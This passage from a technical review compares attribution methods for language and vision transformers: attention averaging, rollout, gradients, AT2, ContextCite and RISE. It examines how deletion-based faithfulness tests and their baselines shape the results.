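|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores came second on Soft-NS, ahead of every established method, because they kept 80 words. HETA's lead on the original tests may have a similar cause. On one task with GPT-J, its Soft-NC was 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the next best method. Pramanik and colleagues do not report how many words each method kept, so the size of any effect is unknown.

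Huang and Chan correct the tests by raising each of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the scores average a target $\pi$. With three scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, the test would keep 1.1 words on average. Taking square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$) changes the scores to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which preserves their order and raises the average number of words kept to 1.6. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

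With this correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS in both models Huang and Chan tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the established families of methods became almost impossible to tell apart. Averaged over five datasets, last-layer attention scored 0.493 in one model and 0.461 in the other, plain gradients 0.500 and 0.467, integrated gradients 0.504 and 0.458, and Value Zeroing 0.495 and 0.463. Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words remained. The test did not include rollout.

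The corrected Soft-NC showed larger differences in one of the models, but these came mainly from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. With BoolQ included, plain gradients averaged 0.878 and attention 0.768 in that model. Without it, the averages would be 0.54 for gradients and 0.57 for attention.

### Deletion as a yardstick

On BoolQ, the corrected Soft-NC in that model was between 1.56 and 2.40 for all methods, including 1.89 for random scores, so zeroing part of the text changed the output more than zeroing all of it. If the test measured only lost information, a partial loss would not normally have a larger effect than a total one. The unfamiliar input itself probably caused part of the change.

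Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They compared their method with activation patching, which uses activations from real text, on the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B in a task of identifying the right name in a sentence. Among the heads with a clear effect, the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.905 and always agreed in sign. Over all heads, the correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had a negligible effect and small errors put them in an arbitrary order. The comparison supports the method's scores for heads, but they did not run the same check on the token rankings in the table above.

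Jain and Wallace considered the same kind of noise in correlations over all the words of a long text. The misattribution rate avoids this noise because it is computed from only the top ten words. It also better matches how people read heatmaps, since they notice the highlighted words and ignore the rest.

Removing tokens reveals little about their importance when several words carry the same information. On the film reviews, a random order gave a disruption of 84.4 and a recovery of 85.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the model evidently kept most of its confidence whichever words were removed. On SQuAD, where the answer is usually in one place, both figures were close to 50. A low total on the reviews may therefore mean that a method chose the wrong words, or that it chose good ones but other words carried the same information.

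Testing scores against ablation also gives an advantage to scores that are computed in a similar way. If the test zeroes one embedding at a time, ranking tokens by the effect of zeroing each embedding gives a perfect result by definition, even if a different replacement would have produced another order. Huang and Chan therefore propose running their tests in two ways. In one, the model recalculates its attention after words are removed. In the other, the attention weights stay as they were for the full text, so the output changes mainly because content is missing. An attention sink can look important in the first version and unimportant in the second.

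Each of the three 2026 papers introduces its own method. HETA and Layer-wise Target Propagation scored best in most or all of the main comparisons in their own papers, while Grad-ELLM had the best average only on the corrected Soft-NC. The results for older methods are more informative, because the authors had less reason to favour one of these over another. Settings can still affect these results. For example, Huang and Chan approximated integrated gradients with 16 steps to save memory, and a finer approximation might have given different scores.

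## Attention heads weighted to predict ablation effects

Averaging attention over all heads counts every head equally, whether or not it affects the output. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave each head its own coefficient, chosen so that the weighted sum predicts the effects of ablation. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), does this about as well as methods that run dozens of ablations on every text. This is the strongest evidence that attention weights contain usable information about which tokens influence the output.

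### Scores from random deletions

AT2 builds on ContextCite, a method that makes no use of attention. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to find the parts of a supplied text, such as a news article, that lead a model to make a particular statement. They divide the text into sources, usually sentences, and delete a random half of them on average. They then record the probability $f$ that the model would still give its original response, and repeat this with other random deletions. Finally, they fit a linear model:

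$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_s w_s v_s$$

Here $v_s$ is 1 if source $s$ stays in the text and 0 if it doesn't, and the fitted weight $w_s$ is the source's score. LASSO regression pushes most weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Deleting random sets of tokens also detects some of the redundancy that deleting one token at a time misses. In the earlier review, either "excellent" or "superb" might be enough for the verdict. With random deletions, the verdict is always unchanged when "excellent" stays, and unchanged half the time when it is deleted. A linear fit without LASSO's shrinkage therefore credits each word with half of the effect.

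The ContextCite paper also tested attention averaged over all heads and layers. This average performed almost as well as ContextCite in Llama-3-8B but did poorly in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, so its accuracy can depend on the model. ContextCite was more reliable but needs at least 32 extra runs of the model for every response.

### One coefficient per head

AT2 runs the ablations on a set of training texts and reuses what it has learned on new ones.

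1. For each head $h$ and source $s$, it adds up the attention weights on the source's tokens and averages the total over the tokens of the generated sentence. Call the result $A^h_s$.
2. The source's score is $\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h A^h_s$, where the sum covers all heads in all layers and $\theta_h$ is the coefficient of head $h$. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 such coefficients.
3. On each training text, it masks a random half of the sources on average, so that no head can attend to them, and records the probability of the original sentence.
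4. It adds up the scores of the sources that remain. It then adjusts the coefficients until these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the logits of the recorded probabilities.
5. For a new text, it only has to combine the attention weights using the fitted coefficients.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 texts with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 runs of the model. All coefficients start equal, so before training AT2 ranks the sources exactly as averaged attention does. Any later difference in the ranking comes from the ablations.

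### How averaging misplaces credit

In one of the paper's examples, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and answers a question about a player's shortest field goal, mentioning three distances. Head 4 in layer 19 attends to exactly those three numbers in the report, while the two other heads shown attend to seemingly unrelated words. Averaged attention gives its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. AT2 highlights the words related to the answer, and so does a method fitted to 256 ablations of the same text.

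Three invented heads show how this can happen.

| | Weight on the answer | Weight on a filler word |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, which supplies the answer | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Head 2, which has no effect on the output | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Head 3, which has no effect on the output | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average of the three | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Weighted sum with coefficients 1, 0 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The filler word ranks first in the average because two idle heads outweigh the useful one. *RCStat* (2025) shows a milder case from a real model. In layer 15, the head that the paper's scoring technique ranked highest attended precisely to the number in the answer, while the average over the layer's heads also highlighted several unrelated tokens.

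Taking the largest weight instead of the average would keep idle heads from diluting a useful one, but a single idle head with a large weight could then determine the score. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses max-pooling to select information, and it lists both the max-pooling and the method's dependence on the quality of the model's attention as limits on the method's scope.

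A coefficient cannot correct an error within a single head. In the earlier example, a head gave S a weight of 0.8 and C a weight of 0.1, although S contributed nothing to its output. Any positive coefficient leaves S's score eight times C's. A second head with a negative coefficient, which AT2 allows, can correct this. If the second head gives S 0.8 and C 0.02, subtracting its weights from the first head's leaves 0 for S and 0.08 for C. The fit could remove a sink's credit this way without using the value vectors, but only if the two heads also attend to the sink about equally in other texts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not examine whether their coefficients work this way.

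Averaged attention may fail in the Phi models because of where the useful heads are. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, so an average over all layers includes many heads that add little to the prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the large coefficients are spread more evenly across layers. Attention sinks at the start of the prompt are an unlikely explanation, because the opening marker is not part of the supplied text and none of the methods scores it.

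A head with a small coefficient may still affect the prediction, however. The ablations removed tokens, not heads, and if two heads have the same attention pattern, the fit can divide the credit between them in any proportion. Averaging over heads is not always harmful, since the single-path score starts from head averages and still predicted replacement effects well in Qwen3 and Llama.

### Accuracy and cost

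Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using four datasets. They also traced the final answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, back to its earlier reasoning. They evaluated 400 examples per dataset with two measures. The first is the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scored sources. The second, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is the rank correlation, across random ablations, between the response's probability and the summed scores of the remaining sources.

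AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and a gradient score. It performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure, which fits a separate linear model to each text, even when that procedure used many ablations. This was also true in Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need.

| Score | One-time cost | Extra cost per response |
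|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | At least one backward pass |
| ContextCite's procedure | None | At least 32 forward passes |
| AT2 | About 64,000 forward passes | Less than half a forward pass |

The last figure applies when AT2 has to recompute the attention weights because fast implementations of attention do not store them. After about 2,000 responses, AT2 has saved enough compute to make up for its training, compared with running 32 ablations per response.

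The scores also helped shorten prompts. HotpotQA questions come with several passages, only two of which are relevant. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scored passages, the answers improved more with AT2 than with averaged attention or a separate fit to 32 ablations.

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same method to find the image regions that influence a model's written reasoning. They also fitted one coefficient per head, using 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. The table gives averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

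| Score | LDS | Drop after removing the top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Fitted heads | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

A drop of 1.00 reduces the probability of the text to 37 per cent of its original value, and a drop of 0.29 reduces it to 75 per cent. In the three other models, fitted heads had an LDS of 0.70, compared with 0.40 or 0.41 for averaged attention.

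Random scores probably reach an LDS of 0.31 because they are all positive, so their sum rises with the number of regions that remain, as the probability of the original text usually does. Averaged attention has an LDS only about 0.1 higher than random scores. Kang and colleagues tried deeper networks on the same attention features and found them no more accurate than the linear sum.

### New tasks and new kinds of text

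AT2 did about as well with coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions as with coefficients trained on the task itself. This suggests that much the same heads are useful for summarising and answering questions. But the general collection differed only modestly from the test datasets, since it also consisted of texts with a question or instruction attached, and its prompts had the same layout as those of some of the test datasets.

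Kang and colleagues tested a larger change by training on one kind of task and testing on another. The LDS averaged 0.59 over all such pairs, compared with 0.72 when the training and test tasks matched. More than half of the advantage over averaged attention remained, but the transferred coefficients did worse than the input gradient, which averaged 0.64. Training on mathematics and testing on documents gave 0.54. Training on a mixture of all five tasks brought the average back to 0.72.

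The accuracy also depended on whether the model was reasoning correctly. Kang and colleagues had trained the coefficients only on examples with correct final answers. When the reasoning led to a wrong answer, the match between predicted and measured effects started to worsen after about a fifth of the text. The scores would therefore be less accurate for a user looking for the cause of a mistake than for one checking a correct answer.

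Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, tested AT2's published coefficients on conversations in which a model calls tools, for example to cancel a flight. The task was to find the earlier turns that a statement depends on. They compared the results with reference graphs of these dependencies, which language models drew up and people partly checked. The table gives the F1 score for the dependencies, in per cent. A single pass scores all earlier turns once, while recursive tracing repeats the procedure from the turns it has found.

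| Model and dataset | Averaged attention, single pass | AT2, single pass | Averaged attention, recursive | AT2, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConFETTI | 39.5 | 39.6 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TauBench | 20.3 | 17.0 | 52.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ConFETTI | 39.5 | 40.7 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TauBench | 20.6 | 19.1 | 55.0 | 62.8 |

AT2 has no consistent advantage here. In a single pass, it found more of the original sources in all four rows (for example, 44.8 rather than 34.6 per cent for Qwen on ConFETTI), but the F1 score hardly rose, and on TauBench the score fell.

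The reference graphs record where information came from, not how removing a message changes the output, so these results do not show that AT2 predicts ablation effects badly in such conversations. If a customer gives a booking number and the model repeats it, the model may later read the number from its own copy. Removing the customer's message might then change nothing, so a correct influence score would be low even though the graph marks that message as the source. ContextCite, which measures ablation effects directly, had no clear advantage either. With recursive tracing, its F1 score was 65.1 to 67.0 across four models, compared with 65.7 to 73.0 for averaged attention.

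### What the ablations supply

Once AT2 has its coefficients, it needs only attention weights, but the 64,000 training runs determined which heads to count. Attention alone would not have revealed this. AT2 therefore shows that attention weights can predict influence after calibration. It does not support reading an uncalibrated heatmap, such as averaged attention. The comparison with gradients also favours AT2 because AT2 was trained and tested on the same kind of ablation.

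The training objective also does not determine the size of the scores. A correlation stays the same if all scores for a text double, so AT2 learns which sources matter more, but not how much they matter. If the model answers entirely from memory, some token in the supplied text will still have the highest score, whereas ContextCite can give every source a weight of zero. But a contribution score does not measure how much the model could have produced without the text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) therefore compares ContextCite's scores with a baseline in which the model gets no context.

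Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that AT2 also cannot represent interactions between tokens, because it sums separate scores. They add that attention, which supplies AT2's features, helps produce the whole distribution of possible next words. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to evidence for both. When the model then writes "cat", the evidence for "dog" can still receive a positive score, although removing it might make "cat" more likely.

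The results are less informative about individual tokens when the sources are larger. AT2 did well with both single tokens and sentences, but ContextCite mainly scores sentences, Kang and colleagues score image regions, and Tang and colleagues score whole turns. A sentence that contains the answer gets a high score as a unit, so a good result for sentences cannot show whether the method would also credit the filler words inside them.

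## Rollout and gradient methods on vision transformers

The tokens of a vision transformer are square patches of an image. ViT-B/16, a widely used model, divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. The classification token, [CLS], brings the total to 197 tokens. To explain a classification, researchers take [CLS]'s scores for the 196 patches, arrange them in the grid and enlarge it to the size of the image.

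When a method gives credit to patches that play no part in the prediction, the heatmap often highlights background. This makes suspicious scores easier to spot than in text, but highlighted background isn't always an error. A classifier may recognise a boat partly by the water around it, in which case the heatmap should highlight the water. Testing whether a patch matters requires altering it and checking whether the prediction changes, as with words.

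Studies of image models disagree on whether rollout or gradient methods find the patches that matter to the prediction. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use different gradient methods and remove patches in different ways.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf objected that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens, cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and gives the same heatmap for "dog" as for "cat" when a picture shows both.

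Their own method keeps rollout's multiplication across layers but changes what goes into each layer's matrix:

$$\bar{A} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} \left(\nabla A^h \odot R^h\right)^+$$

Here $\nabla A^h$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to the attention weights of head $h$, and $R^h$ is the relevance that a form of layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to the same weights. $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means that negative results are set to zero.

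Using the derivatives of the class score corrects two errors described earlier. In the three-token example, the derivative for S is zero because its value vector is zero, so S gets no credit. A head that has no effect on the class score also has derivatives of zero, so such heads cannot outweigh a useful one.

However, the method shows only the evidence for a class. A patch that counts against "dog" gets a zero, the same as a patch that has no effect. To find the opposing evidence, a user would have to compute a second heatmap for another class.

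Chefer and colleagues tested the heatmaps on ViT-base with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They masked 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and calculated the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 images.

Grad-CAM is a standard way to make heatmaps for convolutional networks. It weights each channel of a late layer by its average gradient, sums the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values.

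| Heatmap | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly labelled object or background | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 67.8% | 46.4% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 64.4% | 40.8% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7% | 62.0% |

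Despite the objections to it, rollout did better than last-layer attention and Grad-CAM on all four measures. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, it scored only about one point below the new method.

Most of the new method's advantage comes from the gradients and the relevance scores. Using them in the last layer alone gave 18.0 on the first measure, compared with 24.0 for the plain attention weights of that layer. Multiplying across all layers lowered the result by only one more point. The contributions of the gradients and relevance scores also overlap, since replacing the gradients with the attention weights raised the full method's result only from 17.0 to 18.2.

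The last two columns of the table are weaker evidence about faithfulness because they measure whether a heatmap covers the object, and the model may have used only part of the object or something next to it. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a good heatmap should include all of an object's pixels or only the few places that decide the label.

### A stable but nearly flat heatmap

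In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models, using 1,000 ImageNet images in which objects had been outlined. Rollout could run only on ViT-B/16, because the other seven models have no classification token that attends to every patch. The table gives results for six of the methods on ViT-B/16.

| Method | Highest score falls inside the object's box | Faithfulness estimate | Sensitivity to small changes in the image | Concentration of the scores |
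|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | −0.120 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | −0.025 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.013 | 1.94 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.016 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | −0.050 | 2.69 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.089 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Rollout's heatmaps changed less than those of any other method when the image changed slightly. But this stability is weak evidence of their quality, because a heatmap that never changed would get a perfect score. The low concentration shows that rollout spread its credit almost evenly over the image. Its highest-scored pixel fell inside the rectangle around the object in 64 per cent of images, compared with 61 per cent for a random pixel, and integrated gradients did no better.

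The faithfulness estimate measures how well a method's scores agree with the change in the output when the corresponding pixels are removed. Rollout had the lowest value of all 13 methods, but seven of the 13 were negative on this model. The estimate also varied strangely between models. Plain gradients, for example, scored −0.050 on ViT-B/16 and 0.307 on another transformer. On a second measure, faithfulness correlation, rollout scored −0.023, and every method on ViT-B/16 scored between −0.027 and 0.023.

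Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the second measure does not distinguish between methods, and they call the result on the first measure inconclusive. They also excluded rollout from their statistical tests because they ran it on only one model. The two negative values are therefore poor evidence that rollout is less faithful than gradients.

The results may be this weak because the tests change very little of the image at a time. The faithfulness estimate removes 448 features per step, and the faithfulness correlation changes 224. If each feature is a pixel, even 448 features cover less than two of the 196 patches, so the output may barely change. Chefer and colleagues, by contrast, removed at least a tenth of the image.

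Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score before testing it. For signed methods such as AttnLRP and integrated gradients, this ranks pixels that oppose the prediction alongside pixels that support it, although removing them has opposite effects. This may have lowered the results of these methods. It cannot explain rollout's low value, because rollout's scores are never negative and taking the absolute value leaves them unchanged.

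### Why rollout can outline an object and miss it

The two studies seem to contradict each other about where rollout assigns credit. In the first, rollout separated objects from their background fairly well, but in the second, its highest score was hardly more likely to fall on the object than a randomly chosen pixel was.

A nearly flat heatmap can label most patches correctly and still have its highest score in the background. Suppose an image has ten patches, and four of them show the object. A heatmap gives these four a score of 0.102 each, five background patches 0.097 each, and the last background patch 0.107, for an average of 0.1. Chefer and colleagues counted every pixel with an above-average score as part of the object. That rule labels nine of the ten patches correctly, but the heatmap fails the test that uses only the peak, because its highest score is in the background.

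Such a heatmap can also do well in a deletion test, which removes patches in order of their scores and ignores how large the scores are. The test removes the misplaced patch first and the four object patches directly after it. How much the misplaced credit matters depends on how people use the heatmap. It will mislead anyone who looks for the brightest spot, but removing the lowest-scoring half of the patches will still keep the whole object.

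Grad-CAM's results differ between the two studies for a different reason. It did much worse than rollout in the first study and much better in the second, although both used a ViT of the same size and ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, so researchers have to decide where in a transformer to apply it. Chefer and colleagues used the part of the last attention layer that belongs to [CLS]. Nishankar and colleagues used the patch vectors at the start of the last block. When they ran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 again with another implementation, its average sensitivity to small changes fell from 1.94 to 0.27. Comparisons between rollout and Grad-CAM on a vision transformer can therefore involve quite different versions of Grad-CAM.

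### Wafer maps and an empty rival

The strongest result for rollout comes from *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, which tested heatmaps on semiconductor wafer maps, charts of which chips on a silicon disc passed or failed. A small model, ViT-Tiny, sorts the maps into eight defect patterns and a no-pattern class. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and each patch is 4 × 4, giving 256 patches.

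The paper's deletion test set pixels to zero from the highest-scored down and recorded the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. Its insertion test started from an empty image and added the highest-scored pixels first. One of the rankings came from RISE, which needs no access to the model's internals. It runs the model on the image under 4,000 random masks and scores each pixel by how probable the class is when that pixel is visible.

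The last column of the table gives results for MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products. Another ViT-Tiny classified the products as defective or good.

| Ranking | Wafer maps, deletion (lower is better) | Wafer maps, insertion (higher is better) | MVTec, deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 | 0.770 |
| Final-layer attention | 0.367 | – | 0.857 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 | – |
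| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 | 0.656 |
| Random order | 0.480 | 0.480 | – |

On the wafer maps, rollout did far better than a random order, while Grad-CAM did slightly worse than random. Grad-CAM's result may be due to where it was applied. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector, so the gradient is zero for every patch vector. Chefer and colleagues and Nishankar and colleagues both point out this problem and therefore applied Grad-CAM elsewhere. The wafer study applied it to "the last Transformer encoder layer". If that means the layer's output, the heatmap is blank and the order of the pixels is arbitrary, which would explain a result so close to random. One of the paper's examples shows a blank Grad-CAM heatmap for ViT-Tiny.

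The comparison with final-layer attention does not have this weakness. Over three training runs, final-layer attention averaged 0.367 and rollout averaged 0.211, so combining the layers helped considerably, as it did on ViT-base. In language models, by contrast, rollout usually did worse than a simple average of the attention weights. One reason may be that vision transformers have no causal mask to favour early positions.

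In most classes, rollout's heatmaps still gave doubtful credit to a recurring set of bright spots near the wafer's circular edge. The paper suggests that at these spots the model attends to the boundary between wafer and background, not to evidence for the class. Deleting only these spots would show whether the prediction depends on them.

RISE did better than rollout on the wafer maps, but it required 4,000 runs of the model per image instead of one. RISE also has an advantage because it scores pixels by setting them to zero, the same intervention the test uses.

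### What replaces the deleted pixels

Rollout's good result on the wafer maps depends on setting deleted pixels to zero. When the same study replaced them with a blurred version of the image, rollout's deletion score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693. The score for Grad-CAM on ResNet18, a convolutional network, worsened from 0.486 to 0.559, but this was now the best of the four models, each tested with its own method.

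On a wafer map, zero is the value of the area outside the disc, so setting a defect to zero erases it. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so if those are defective too, part of the defect may survive and the model may remain confident even when the heatmap marked the right place. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer zeros for wafer maps. It does not report a random-order baseline for the blurred version, so we can't tell whether the score of 0.693 is better than chance.

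The size of the object also matters. For wafers with a defect in the centre, rollout had a deletion score of 0.073, compared with 0.367 and 0.476 for Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks. When the defect covered nearly the whole wafer, rollout scored 0.189 and Grad-CAM scored 0.195 and 0.151. Removing almost any part of such an image removes some of the evidence, so a precise heatmap has little advantage over a vague one. For wafers without a defect pattern, where there is no defect to remove, rollout scored 0.593.

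### The reversal on MVTec

On the product photographs, each of the four models was explained with its own method, and rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion score. Grad-CAM scored 0.413 on ResNet18 and 0.671 on DenseNet121, both convolutional networks, and 0.509 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid of features. The study reports no Grad-CAM result for ViT-Tiny on these photographs, so the reversal comes from comparing different models rather than two explanations of the same model. ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate classifier, with 87 per cent balanced accuracy compared with 92 to 94 for the others.

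Rollout did well on wafers and badly here even though both tests used ViT-Tiny, so model size cannot explain the difference. The wafer model was trained only on wafer maps, while the other was pretrained on ImageNet. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* suggests that pretrained attention may only partially match the new task, but it did not vary the training separately from the images and the task.

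The deletion test may also work less well on MVTec. With two classes, a model that favours neither still gives the predicted class a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.11 for nine classes. All 200 test images showed defective items, and blanked-out areas may look like further damage. A model could then still predict a defect with high confidence after the real one has been removed.

Rollout's heatmaps overlapped the true defects better than those of any other method in the study, with a score of 0.244. Grad-CAM on the other three models scored between 0.10 and 0.14, and RISE on ViT-Tiny scored 0.116. The published results don't show whether the model did not rely on the defects that rollout highlighted, or relied on them and the deletion test did not detect it.

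RISE's lead over rollout on MVTec is also fragile. RISE scored 0.656 with masks on a coarse 8 × 8 grid. On a smaller sample of 50 images, it scored 0.989 with a 16 × 16 grid and 0.914 with a 32 × 32 grid, both worse than rollout's 0.770 on the full sample.

### Leaving out the early layers

Rollout gives every layer the same weight, and some layers may be better left out. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, examined [CLS] attention in the 12-layer DeiT-Tiny. In their example, the attention was noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the animal in the middle layers and drifted towards parts of the background in the last ones. Last-layer attention includes this drift, and rollout accumulates the early noise.

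A shortened version of rollout multiplies only the matrices of layers 7 to 12. It was tested in a system where a small device uses DeiT-Tiny to select the most relevant patches and sends a compressed version of them to a server, where a much larger model, DeiT-III-Large, classifies the image. The shortened rollout gave the server higher accuracy for the same amount of data than either last-layer attention or full rollout. Over the main range of settings, it also matched or exceeded gradient-weighted rollout, and it needs no backward pass.

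The full rollout did surprisingly badly, given that its heatmaps were mostly concentrated on the main object. Im and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches chosen by rollout led to lower accuracy than patches chosen by last-layer attention, unless the device sent only a small fraction of the patches. The shortened rollout includes parts of the object's surroundings, so some of the highlighted background may be useful, at least to the server's model.

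The test measures whether the patches help a second model, DeiT-III-Large. DeiT-Tiny could have not used a patch that helps DeiT-III-Large, or could have relied on one that the larger model doesn't need. The result supports using layers 7 to 12 to select patches, but it does not show that these layers identify what determined DeiT-Tiny's own prediction.

Starting at layer 7 also means that the product traces credit back only to the vectors entering that layer, after the first six layers have mixed information between patches. Reading the result as a map of the image assumes that each of these vectors still mainly represents its own patch. The full rollout is meant to undo that mixing, but it uses the early attention weights that Im and colleagues found too noisy to help.

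They suggest that last-layer attention drifts because each late vector combines information from many patches, so a highly attended background patch could carry information about the animal. Another possible cause is attention sinks, which Fesser and colleagues found in vision transformers. Replacing the background patch's late vector with one from another image would help distinguish these explanations. The prediction should change if the vector carries information about the animal, and stay about the same if the patch is only a sink. Replacing the patch's pixels would not distinguish them, because information about the animal could have reached that position from other patches.
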